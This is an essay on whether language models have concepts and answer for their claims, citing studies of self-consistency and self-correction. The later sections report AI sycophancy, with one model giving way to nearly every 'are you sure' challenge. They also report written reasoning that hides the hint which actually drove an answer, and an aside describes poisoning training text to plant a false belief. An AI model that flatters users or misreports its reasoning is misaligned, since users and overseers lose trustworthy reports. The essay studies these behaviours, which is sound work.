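But if concepts arrived together, as Sellars supposed, the abilities that go with them should tend to arrive together too. Chimpanzees show some of these abilities but not others. They stop trusting a rattle once they have seen a stone, but when one cup is certain to hold food, they choose it only half the time. Perhaps the cup task is just hard to follow. Engelmann and colleagues tried to make it easier by leaving the empty cup open as a reminder, but the chimpanzees did no better.

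Comparison with children doesn't give a single ranking either, so the chimpanzees are not simply at an earlier stage of children's development. In the three-cup task, they scored between two-and-a-half-year-olds (47 per cent) and three-year-olds (60 per cent), although the children had some extra training. When the experimenters removed the apple from one of two pairs of cups, the chimpanzees turned to the other pair in 85 per cent of trials, which puts them between four- and five-year-olds.

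These results fit the view that having concepts is a matter of degree in several respects: how widely an animal can use a concept, how independently of its stimulus it can use it, and how well it can revise what it has done with it. An animal may do better in one respect than in another. Someone could still hold that thought requires logical words or mutual criticism. But that requirement would pick out only one difference among several, and anyone defending it would have to explain why everything animals do without meeting it falls short of thought, including a chimpanzee's giving up its choice because it learned that a stone had made the noise.

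## Whether language models take part in giving and asking for reasons

A chimpanzee can give up a choice when the evidence for it turns out to be bad, but it can't say why. A language model can state a reason for nearly anything it says, and when a user objects, it will often defend the claim or take it back. It therefore seems to exchange reasons with others, which Brandom requires and no chimpanzee does. Critics reply that it only produces the kind of text people write when they exchange reasons.

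### Why fluent reasoning might not be enough

In 2023 the journal *Nature* and two organisations that advise journal editors opposed listing ChatGPT as an author of scientific papers. They held that a program can't take responsibility for what it writes, even if it contributes something useful. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, argues that understanding a claim requires being able to take responsibility for it, so a program that can't do this doesn't count as a user of language either.

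Sambrotta starts from a premise shared by many defenders of language models, that understanding a word is mastering its inferential role. He grants that computers can draw conclusions and detect contradictions. But he thinks this shows only that they are disposed to make certain inferences, whereas a word's role depends on norms that speakers bind themselves by. Examining a machine's internal workings wouldn't show whether it follows such norms, because in his view following a rule doesn't consist in having the right internal state. (His title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of.) He thinks a machine needs to be something that others can hold to account, and that learns from its mistakes when they do.

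Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends an article that compares how children and models learn. According to the article, adults who correct a child not only sort her words into good and bad but also treat her as having made a commitment, which she has to defend or withdraw. A model learns only regularities in sequences of words, even when feedback gives it a kind of correction. On this view, a model that offers a reason or retracts a claim is simulating assertion.

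The claim about word sequences is the weaker part of this case. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting tokens, but as Millière and Buckner pointed out, we can't infer from this what the network learned to do in order to predict them. A network could predict how sentences like "The tie is scarlet all over, so it isn't" will continue, for any colour or garment, by registering that colours exclude one another.

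The claim about commitment is harder to assess, because Sambrotta rules out most of the evidence that could bear on it. In the commentary he says that nobody can infer understanding from outputs alone, and in 2023 he had already said that internal states don't settle the question. That leaves the model's place in a community, which depends partly on how people choose to treat it. If people began to hold models to their statements, he would presumably still deny that the models understood, because a commitment requires an agent that can bear it. But then whether a model is such an agent must depend partly on its behaviour or organisation.

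Critics can also make their case without any claim about norms. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if they were produced with certain kinds of intention, which models can't plausibly have. Hattiangadi denies that meaning is normative, so she can reject much of what Sambrotta says about rules and still agree with him about chatbots. The claim that models can't have the required intentions is open to question, though, because a model that noticed a missing step in its plan and restored it would have something like an intention, even if this is far from intending to mean red by "red".

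### Concepts without feeling

In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli starts from the same theory of concepts but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, the website of a 2025 conference in Zürich, summarises his talk on the argument. Simonelli holds that inferential connections are enough to make any concept the concept it is, even one like red, and that a network can master those inferences by training on text alone. If both claims are true, language models have concepts and are, in Brandom's terms, sapient without being sentient. A model could then understand what red is without ever having felt or seen anything.

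Simonelli and Sambrotta agree that concepts are inferential roles but disagree about what it takes to master one. Simonelli thinks a model has mastered a role if it draws the right inferences, while Sambrotta thinks the model must also be bound by those inferences.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain why the theory suits language models well. Programmers built the rules of logic into older AI systems, which made everyday inferences hard to capture. A language model learns to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" by training on text in which people make that inference. Its inferences are therefore material inferences in Sellars's sense, and it learns logic from the same text. At the Zürich conference, André Freitas argued that models are fairly good at material inference but are not yet formal reasoners.

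If people write both "Brown cows are dangerous" and "Bachelors are unmarried", a language model learns the two sentences in the same way. It therefore doesn't draw the line between meaning and belief that Fodor and Lepore demanded. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following Quine, that nobody can draw that line cleanly. This is a fair defence of models, but inferentialists still have to explain which connections two people must share to mean the same thing by a word.

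A more direct objection to Simonelli's claim about text is that Brandom doesn't think links between sentences are enough for a concept. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* notes that inferentialists also count perception as an input to language and intentional action as an output, in line with Sellars's entry and departure transitions. Arai and Tsugawa accept that a model trained only on text fits what Brandom calls hyper-inferentialism, which leaves perception out, rather than the "strong" inferentialism he defends.

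Simonelli could answer that the text describes the inputs and outputs. A model can learn from it that people who look at a tie in daylight can usually tell its colour, and the woman blind from birth knows this in much the same way. But she can also find a tie by touch and hand it to someone, so some of her words are connected directly to what she feels and does. The objection therefore has force against a model that only receives text, but much less against one that also takes photographs as input and can operate other software.

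Arai and Tsugawa add that a text-only model learns about the world only through people, who can mislead it. They say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would likely come to believe it. This may underestimate the rest of the text, which would still mention apple-red cheeks, painters mixing red for a bowl of apples, and shoppers choosing between red apples and green ones. Unless someone also changed these passages, the model would have evidence against the false claim, though it might not use that evidence.

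### Whether a model has a world of its own

M. Beatrice Fazi accepts that models are cut off from the world but doesn't think this prevents them from producing genuine language. In a 2024 paper she argued that they produce it by synthesis, Kant's term for combining separate representations into a unity. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she maintains that a model constructs "a representational world within" and does not refer to the world outside it.

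Fazi was replying to the media theorist Shane Denson, who doubts in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of a separate world for each model is coherent. Denson draws on Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes, which answered philosophers who had suggested that people with very different languages live, in effect, in different worlds. Davidson argued that if we couldn't translate most of what some creatures said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. We do understand what models write about apples and ties, so by this reasoning they can't be describing a world closed off from ours. Denson uses ideas from Jean-Paul Sartre to propose that the synthesis is open and distributed instead of enclosed within the model. Fazi replies that a structuralist reading of Kant, which emphasizes relations among elements, gives a better account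 of how models work.

Fazi may be right about how models put text together, but synthesis that concerned only a model's internal world wouldn't be judgment in Kant's sense. Kant thought that combining representations matters because it allows a thinker to say "The body is heavy" and claim to be correct for everyone. Suppose that a model's "The tomato is red" concerned only a tomato in its internal world. A user who looked at the tomato on her table and said "No, it's green" wouldn't be contradicting the model, and neither could correct the other.

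Denson's proposal allows the model and the user to disagree, since they would be talking about the same tomato. But if the synthesis is distributed, the user presumably does part of it when she reads the words, which makes it less clear that the model has judged anything.

### What a rating changes

Some philosophers distinguish a network that has only learned to predict text from a chatbot trained on people's reactions. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies views partly by whether they attribute meaning to the network, the chatbot or both. The distinction would matter a great deal if feedback corrected chatbots in the way that makes a child answerable for her words. Arai and Tsugawa come close to saying that it does. They describe negative feedback as a form of "sanctioning", Brandom's word for how members of a community enforce their norms, and hold that people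 and conversational models together establish what counts as correct.

In the standard procedure they describe, training on feedback has three steps:

1. People compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

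For each pair of answers, the reward model is trained to make this quantity small:

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as 103 and 101.

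So the comparison teaches the reward model which answer is better, not whether either is right. Suppose a model describes a photograph of an orange cup, once as red and once as blue. A rater who has to choose will probably prefer "red", and training will then make "red" more likely. Nell's father would have said no to both. Developers can avoid this by asking raters to mark answers true or false, or by having a program check answers to sums, but then the added check, not the comparison, supplies the standard of truth.

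Her father is also looking at the cup when he corrects her, whereas the rater usually sees only text. Most of the scores that shape the language model come from the reward model, which has learned to imitate raters. In another variant, other language models give the feedback. Arai and Tsugawa regard this as a practice that has norms but no humans. But models that learned from similar text may make the same errors and mark them as correct in one another's output, like the townspeople who never carried.

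The changes in Nell and in the model as they learn are more alike than Sambrotta suggests. Nell's brain changes and so do the model's weights, and neither learner has to understand the standard for this to happen. Sellars said that a beginner's words can function properly while she has only uniformities of behaviour. If we accept this of a two-year-old, a critic can't dismiss a model merely because it also began with regularities.

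When a language model is trained on ratings, an algorithm uses each numerical rating to change the model's weights, and the usual procedure gives the model no chance to object. Nell can't contest a correction at two either, but at five she can say "It is red, look!" and carry the cup to the window, and her father may then admit that he was wrong. The model can object in a conversation, when a user tells it that the cup is orange. It may ask about the lighting, or accept the point and use it in later answers in that conversation. But its weights normally stay the same, so it may make the same mistake with the next user.

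This seems to me the most important difference between the two kinds of learning. When Nell's father says "No, that's orange", his remark changes what she will say tomorrow and gives her something to answer. The ratings that change a model lastingly are normally ones it can't answer. It can answer arguments in a conversation, but these normally leave no lasting change. It can correct a user whose sums don't add up, but what it learns from her reply usually lasts only for that conversation. Developers can reduce this difference by giving a chatbot a record of earlier conversations, or by later training it on its disputes with users.

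Sambrotta instead locates the difference in the attitudes of the people doing the correcting. People who correct a child consider her answerable for what she said, while a rater may think only that one text is better than another. Two raters could always choose the same answers even if one thought of the model as a pupil who ought to know better and the other thought of her own work as sorting fruit. The same training on either rater's choices would produce the same model, so their attitudes can't affect what it is able to do. On Brandom's account, however, such attitudes can affect the model's standing, as the recruiting officer's attitude affected the standing of the man who took the shilling.

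Arai and Tsugawa's position has a different weakness because it makes truth, for a conversational model, depend on agreement between the model and the people it deals with. If every rater believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the claim would still be false. Brandom denies that anyone's agreement settles what is correct, so his theory gives Arai and Tsugawa less support here than they suppose. They leave open whether language models are sapient.

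### What a chatbot does when it states something

Philosophers who disagree about concepts can still ask what kind of act, if any, a chatbot performs. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" in answer to a question has said something. The issue is clearer when somebody relies on the answer. Suppose a railway company's chatbot tells a traveller that the 9.15 takes bicycles. She arrives with her bicycle, and the guard turns her away. Did the chatbot assert something false?

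Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Sambrotta discusses, link assertion to two conditions. The output must have the function of describing how things are, and others must be able to sanction whatever produced it. The railway's chatbot plausibly meets the first condition, since the company deployed it to give travellers facts about trains. It is much less clear whether anyone can sanction it. Sambrotta thinks meeting both conditions would not be enough, because an asserter must also respond to the norms of inference.

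On the proxy-assertion view, the chatbot speaks for the company, as a recorded announcement does. This fits the railway case well. The traveller can reasonably complain to the company, which would have a poor defence if it said that no employee had ever considered whether the 9.15 takes bicycles. A human spokesperson also commits her employer to things the employer hasn't thought about. Sambrotta objects that in a typical conversation with a language model, no clear principal is responsible for the content. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how many buttons Kant's coat had, its developer has no view about this and probably doesn't want to be taken as having one. The objection shows that not every output is a proxy assertion, but it doesn't apply to the railway's chatbot, which has a clear principal.

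Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, which places them between a system that asserts nothing and a full speaker, like a child in the early stages of learning to talk. Sambrotta replies that a child partially grasps the norms of inference, while a model doesn't grasp them at all because it responds to statistical norms instead. That reply depends on the weaker part of his case. A better reason to hesitate is that the model doesn't resemble a beginner. It draws inferences no small child could follow, but it can't be held to a promise the way a child can be held at lunch to one she made that morning. The model's ability may be partial, but comparing it to an early stage of learning suggests that it will become a full speaker by doing more of the same.

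Fintan Mallory's fictionalism (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. Users treat the outputs as if an agent had asserted them, and can learn something about the real world by doing so. Similarly, someone who says that a town lies on the heel of the Italian boot doesn't believe that Italy is a boot, but listeners learn where the town is. The account explains why sensible people talk to chatbots as they do. It fits the traveller less well, because she believed, rather than pretended, that the railway had told her about the 9.15.

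Sambrotta combines the idea of make-believe with his own proposal that chatbots perform "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no agent undertakes the commitment. This is true of a chatbot that speaks for nobody. But if the railway is bound by what its chatbot says, there is a commitment, and it belongs to the railway rather than the chatbot.

### Who could take the blame

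Suppose the traveller goes back to the chatbot and complains. It apologises and replies that the 9.15 doesn't take bicycles. At the same moment, another traveller gets the opposite answer from the same network in a separate conversation. It is then unclear who has withdrawn the claim.

If the speaker is whatever takes part in this one conversation, it has withdrawn the claim and may stand by the withdrawal until the conversation ends. After that, no speaker remains who could be held to it. If the speaker is the trained network, it has withdrawn nothing, since it is still disposed to make the claim. Developers can change that disposition by retraining, but the network may have no record of what it told the traveller. The company can apologise, refund the ticket and correct the chatbot, but it never formed an opinion about the 9.15. When Ada took back "red" in the storeroom, the same person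 had made the claim, remembered it, lost credit for it and could do better next time.

Sambrotta argued in 2023 that we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward, and that responsibility therefore passes to the people associated with them. According to *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, Ulf Hlobil also relies on the idea that AI systems aren't subject to punishment. He concludes that they can't genuinely follow norms unless their nature sets a standard of well-being for them. Reto Gubelmann requires the ability to set one's own goals and sometimes violate them, and doubts that software could have it.

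Brandom allows for sanctions that consist only in a change of standing. If every sanction had to hurt, only sentient creatures could be sapient, and he could not separate sapience from sentience. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation may refuse to accept its quotations without a source. This is a sanction of a sort, and it requires no suffering. The chatbot can respond by producing the source, much as Ada produced the ticket, whereas a faulty thermometer can't regain people's trust by giving a reason. The sanction does require the chatbot to do something different because it has lost the user's trust, and an apology alone would not be enough.

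Bahareh Izadi, also at the Zürich conference, sets three conditions for taking part in the exchange of reasons: recognising others as authorities who can hold one to account, undertaking commitments, and having a standing in the linguistic community. She argues that language models meet none of them. The first condition is the easiest to test. A model that gives way whenever a user objects isn't recognising anyone's authority, because it would give way to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. Giving way only to good objections would be some evidence that a model met this condition, though Izadi could still say that it lacked standing.

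### In the game without playing it

Some writers think that language models have a place in human reasoning but are not participants who answer for what they say. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it."* takes the phrase in its title from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. A practice wall in tennis is in the game in roughly this sense. It never wins a point, but it returns the ball and can show a player that her backhand is weak.

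Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, reaches a similar view by examining one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them by making the model discuss the issue in morally loaded terms and by asking it to suppose an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but in his judgment it didn't clearly acknowledge when it was withdrawing a claim. He concludes that explanations by current models are tools within our space of reasons, "not yet unambiguous participants in it". One answer from one model can't support much generalisation, but it illustrates what to look for.

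The intermediate view accounts for much ordinary use. Suppose a student uses a model to check her essay, and the output identifies a contradiction between her second and fifth pages. If the pages do conflict, she has to change one of them, regardless of what the model understands or whether anyone could blame it. The model has changed what she can claim without needing to be entitled to claim anything itself. But when she can't check the output, as with a date from a book she doesn't own, she needs someone or something to answer for the claim.

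The view works less well as a final classification, because tools of this kind can differ in how much they do with an objection, whereas a practice wall returns every ball according to the same physical laws. Suppose a model recommends allowing AI companions because they reduce loneliness, and then accepts evidence that they don't. If it keeps recommending them for the same reason, the user alone has to keep its claims consistent. If it drops the recommendation or finds another reason for it, and also drops any other claims that depended on the old reason, it does part of that work itself.

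## Tests of whether language models keep to and correct what they say

Speakers normally keep their own claims consistent, and experiments can measure how much of this work a language model does and how much its user has to do. Most of the figures below come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models do better on many tasks, so the scores are largely out of date, but the designs still show what a test of this kind could establish about any model.

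### Defining a rhyme scheme and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but its words didn't rhyme when they asked it to write in that scheme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, the model seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

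"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples, write an example under set constraints and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed about 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks.

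The study's argument depends on the idea of a keystone. An interpretation of a concept sorts every possible example into valid or invalid. A keystone is a set of questions, as small as possible, such that any human interpretation that gets them all right is correct for every example. Keystones are possible because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher soon notices. A handful of sums can likewise show that a pupil has learned to add, because no pupil means quus by "plus". If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no human does, passing an exam written for humans shows much less about whether they understand.

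The study's claim that no human would combine such answers is weak. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Its author still guesses that people would do better than the models. Kant's example of a doctor who knows enough pathology to teach it but misjudges his patient supports the point about definitions. The critique also halves all the error rates, arguing that the study had doubled them. But according to the study, it doubled only the classification scores, so the 40 per cent error rate for writing and editing stands.

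Tests on newer models also find uneven performance. *ConceptARC* groups grid puzzles by the concept they test. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 scored about 80 on puzzles about centres and 44 on puzzles about same and different, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and 18. These results show that success with one concept is a poor guide to success with another, but they don't repeat the potemkin test, because the puzzles don't ask for definitions.

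If a model applied every concept the way it had defined that concept, it would conform to a standard it could also state. This would be good evidence that training had shaped it towards the standard, which is the second way of being answerable, but it would not show that the model could notice a breach of that standard.

### Judging one's own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues came closer to that with a second test. They asked a model to write, for example, a slant rhyme or something that was not one, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was a slant rhyme. GPT-4o's answer conflicted with its own example about 32 per cent of the time. The figure was under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to work through a problem before answering.

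Despite this apparently rapid progress, o3-mini did badly on a related test. The model answered an exam question, wrote new questions on the same concept, answered those, and graded its answers. The researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those, so that it could not score well by approving everything. About a third of the time, o3-mini rejected an answer it had been asked to get right or approved one it had been asked to get wrong.

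One of the study's examples shows how hard such disagreements are to interpret. After correctly answering a question about second cousins, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. When asked to grade this answer, it disagreed with it. But the answer was right, since the two share great-great-grandparents, so changing it would have introduced an error.

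*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of check to ten models and 491 concepts, with 3,951 comparisons between a model's output and its own judgment of that output. Agreement varied systematically with the model and the kind of test. In one case, Gemini 2.5 wrote an example with a list of its attributes, then answered that the example did not have all of them.

Developers can partly close this gap through training. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to favor answers it would accept if asked to check them. The match between the answers models produced and those they accepted improved by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, and the models also became better at producing correct answers.

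The second improvement matters more than the first. A model that makes a mistake and then approves it still agrees with itself, just as the townspeople agreed when they marked one another's sums without carrying. Self-agreement therefore supports the third way of being answerable, recognising and correcting one's own breaches, only where the model's verdicts also track what is correct. These tests also mostly stop at the verdict. A model that says its rhyme fails has recognised a breach, or produced the words of someone who has, but it has not yet corrected the rhyme.

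### Steps that a model would reject elsewhere

A speaker who accepts some premises is committed to what follows from them and is not entitled to infer anything else from them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested how well 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, keep to this rule. The models had to write, check and complete proofs in a very simple formal language, and a program checked every line. The problems used abstract symbols, so remembering facts about the world didn't help.

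A model's proof may infer P from "If P then Q" and "Q", as a student might conclude from a wet street that it had rained. Yet when asked separately whether P follows from those premises, the model may correctly answer that it doesn't. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that this inconsistency was widespread. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how well the inferences in a model's proofs agree with its separate judgments about what follows from what. They report that even the best models were highly unstable in this sense.

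Instability is different from being bad at proofs. On one of the proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent and GPT-4.1 only 35 per cent, but according to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, a model can do well on a single task and still be unstable across tasks. They also saw models reverse their verdicts partway through an answer.

One could read this as evidence that the models have no view about what follows from what and merely produce whatever suits each prompt, but it also counts partly in their favor. Leech suggested that thinkers need only be able, with enough prompting, to see a logical mistake and correct it. A model that rejects the bad step when given that step alone meets the first half of her condition. Mathematicians, too, have circulated proofs with steps they would have rejected at once if a colleague had pointed to them.

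The mathematician then withdraws the step and whatever rested on it. High stability would show that a model applied one standard in both settings, which would make self-correction possible. To show that the model did correct itself, an experimenter would have to show it the rejected step again, as part of its own proof, and see how much of the proof it withdrew.

### Reasoning about what one must and may do

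If concepts involve norms, one question is whether models can reason about norms. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 640 short inferences about obligation and permission. GPT-4o judged 84 per cent of them as the benchmark expected, and 97 per cent when the prompt included a worked example of each pattern of inference.

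In the most striking failure, most of the models often rejected the inference that if something is obligatory, it is permitted, yet they tended to accept the equivalent inference that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory. In the example that Ozeki and colleagues print, however, the question seems to be at fault. The premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference because having a choice suggests that one may also decline, and most English speakers would probably agree.

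In another group of problems, the correct answer depends on the standard used. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation, allows us to infer "You must post the letter or burn it" from "You must post the letter". Hardly anyone finds this inference acceptable, so the benchmark counts it as invalid. The models tended to accept it, which is wrong by the benchmark's standard but correct in standard deontic logic. The study's comparison problems, about certainty and possibility, include none of this kind, so GPT-4o's higher score on them, 94 per cent without worked examples, doesn't show that it is worse at reasoning about norms than about facts.

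GPT-4o got 94 per cent of the inferences right when the sentences agreed with common sense, and 72 per cent when they contradicted it. Psychologists have long known that content affects people's reasoning too, since people accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model is answerable to norms. A lawyer can work out what another country's tax code requires of residents there without being bound by it. Similarly, a model that reasons flawlessly about "must" and "may" has mastered two words and their inferences, and people can assess it by the rules for those words. This doesn't settle whether the model is itself under any obligation. The skill would be useful to a participant in mutual criticism, who has to tell others what they may and may not claim, but a model could have the skill without being a participant.

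### An evaluation drawn from Kripke

A network trained on finitely many sums is in a similar position to the woman whose past sums fitted both plus and quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that an ordinary benchmark only adds more sums to that finite set. They therefore test whether a model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases become less familiar. The ten models they tested, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, were open-weight and well behind the leading systems of 2026.

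In one experiment, a model reads a word problem about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to give the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use that formula on a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Two versions of Qwen3 were tested on 214 such pairs. When they solved the second problem directly, the larger version scored 91.6 per cent and the smaller 90.2. Their scores fell to 86.9 and 72.0 per cent respectively when they had to use their own formula.

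As the quantities became more extreme, the larger model's score fell to 43.5 per cent. It still found the right formula for 191 of the problems, but calculated the answer correctly in only 90 of these, compared with 181 before. The model seems to have failed at the arithmetic rather than misunderstood the formula. A person without pencil and paper would do badly too, and nobody would conclude that she meant something other than multiplication by "times".

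Another experiment gave the models an explicit procedure for addition. They had to add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, and repeat with the remaining digits. The larger Qwen3 model got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 82 to none. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned a rule should get worse gradually, through slips and limits of memory. They treat a sudden collapse on unfamiliar lengths as a sign that the system had learned something narrower.

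Only 24 of the Qwen3 model's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps, which bears on the difference between following a rule and conforming to it. In the other 66, the model gave the answer the procedure requires but hadn't carried out the procedure as written. It may have added by some other method and written out the steps afterwards. The result shows that the model did not reliably follow this rule, but leaves open whether it was following another.

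No such test can answer Kripke's sceptic, as Barman and colleagues recognise. A model that got every sum right up to 35 digits might be computing an operation that departs from addition at 36, and so might the woman. But a long run of success on unfamiliar cases, with the right steps, would make every alternative to addition more contrived, and we have about as much evidence that other people are adding. It would support the claim that training had shaped the model towards addition in particular. If the model also found and corrected its own mistakes in the procedure, that would be evidence of self-correction too.

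### Giving way to good and bad objections

Correcting a mistake involves finding it and then repairing it. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested these abilities separately by telling a model where the error was in its solution. If a user points to an error in the third line and the model repairs it, the model has shown only that it can repair an error once it has been found.

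Early models were poor at correcting their own answers. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it whether they were right. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and to 89 after two, so it must have introduced more errors than it fixed.

The models also gave way easily when challenged. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had users express doubt about a model's answer and ask whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, partly to training on people's ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

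People also give way under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same plainly wrong answer. About a third of the volunteers' answers followed the actors. Unlike Claude 1.3, which faced one person who gave no reason, the volunteers faced a unanimous group.

The important figure is the difference between how often a model withdraws false claims after good objections and how often it withdraws true claims after bad ones. If a model takes back 90 of every 100 false claims after a user explains what is wrong with them, this is impressive only if it does not also take back 90 of every 100 true claims after an equally fluent but mistaken explanation. The experiment in which chimpanzees saw either a stone or a leaf had the same logic, since only one of the two gave them a reason to change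 their minds. An experimenter would also need some clumsy good objections and some polished bad ones, in case the model was responding to style.

A large difference on such a test would be the best evidence described so far that a model is answerable in the third way. It would also partly meet Izadi's condition that a participant recognise others as able to hold it to account.

### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

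Following a rule means doing what it requires because it requires it, so it matters whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether the written reasoning is accurate by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint helped to produce the answer, and an accurate account of its reasoning would mention it.

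In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning made it look as if the model had reached the answer some other way.

An older study of people offers a comparison. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings and none mentioned the pair's position. Nearly all denied that position could have influenced them.

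Such misreports don't show that a speaker has no concepts, since the shoppers make them too and do have concepts. But the shoppers can often report their reasons well enough in other cases, such as when one buys the cheaper pair because it is cheaper. We would want to know how often a model's stated reasons affect its choices. If its stated reason for choosing the gallery is that the museum closes on Mondays, changing the day of the visit to Tuesday should change the choice.

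Philosophers will also differ about how much this test matters. Sellars distinguished what causes a remark from what justifies it, and a reason can be good even if the speaker thought of it afterwards. On Brandom's account, what matters is whether others can hold the speaker to a reason once she has given it. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their knit is committed to preferring that knit, and a friend can point out that the other three pairs have it too. Faithful reasoning would support the claim that a model follows rules rather than merely conforming to them, and would make its self-corrections more believable. Unfaithful reasoning would count against that claim, but it does not by itself show that the model can't take part in criticism.

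### Pressing one answer, and what standing would add

Muhammad tested several of these abilities together in November 2025, when he pressed Claude Sonnet on its answer about AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On his reading, the model had committed itself to four claims: adults should be free to choose AI companions, these companions comfort lonely people, they carry real risks, and governments should therefore regulate them rather than ban them. When he made it use terms such as "manipulative targeting", it replied that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, on the ground that we regulate social media rather than ban it. He objects that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies manipulate users' choices, and that the model did not revise this appeal.

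Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found the companions worsened mental health. The model replied that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed and that a ban would become "more defensible", but it never said that its earlier claim was false. In Muhammad's view, the model described withdrawing the claim without actually withdrawing it. But he had invented the finding, and it is reasonable to answer conditionally when asked to consider evidence that may not exist. A flat retraction might have been a sign of sycophancy. We also can't tell from a single exchange whether the same prompts would have produced a clean retraction the next day.

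Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He answers that a person's lapse occurs within a practice that can repair it. Someone can remind her next week of what she said, and she is then bound by any retraction she makes. Barman and colleagues similarly write that a community goes on correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

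On the view that social standing is required, a model could pass every test in this section and still fall short, because the tests examine what it does with a prompt and not whether anyone can hold it to the result. Failing the tests wouldn't show that a model lacks standing either. Ada was committed to the cloth's being both red and yellow, but she kept her place in the conversation, and her contradiction was a fault in her because she had that place. To test for standing, researchers would have to follow a model and its users for months and record whether claims it withdrew stayed withdrawn days later, whether users trusted it less after a false claim, and whether it could regain their trust by giving better reasons.

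The tests are still relevant to whether such an arrangement would be worth having. If users had tried to hold Claude 1.3 to what it said, it would have taken back true claims almost every time they asked if it was sure, so they could not have used its retractions to judge what was true.
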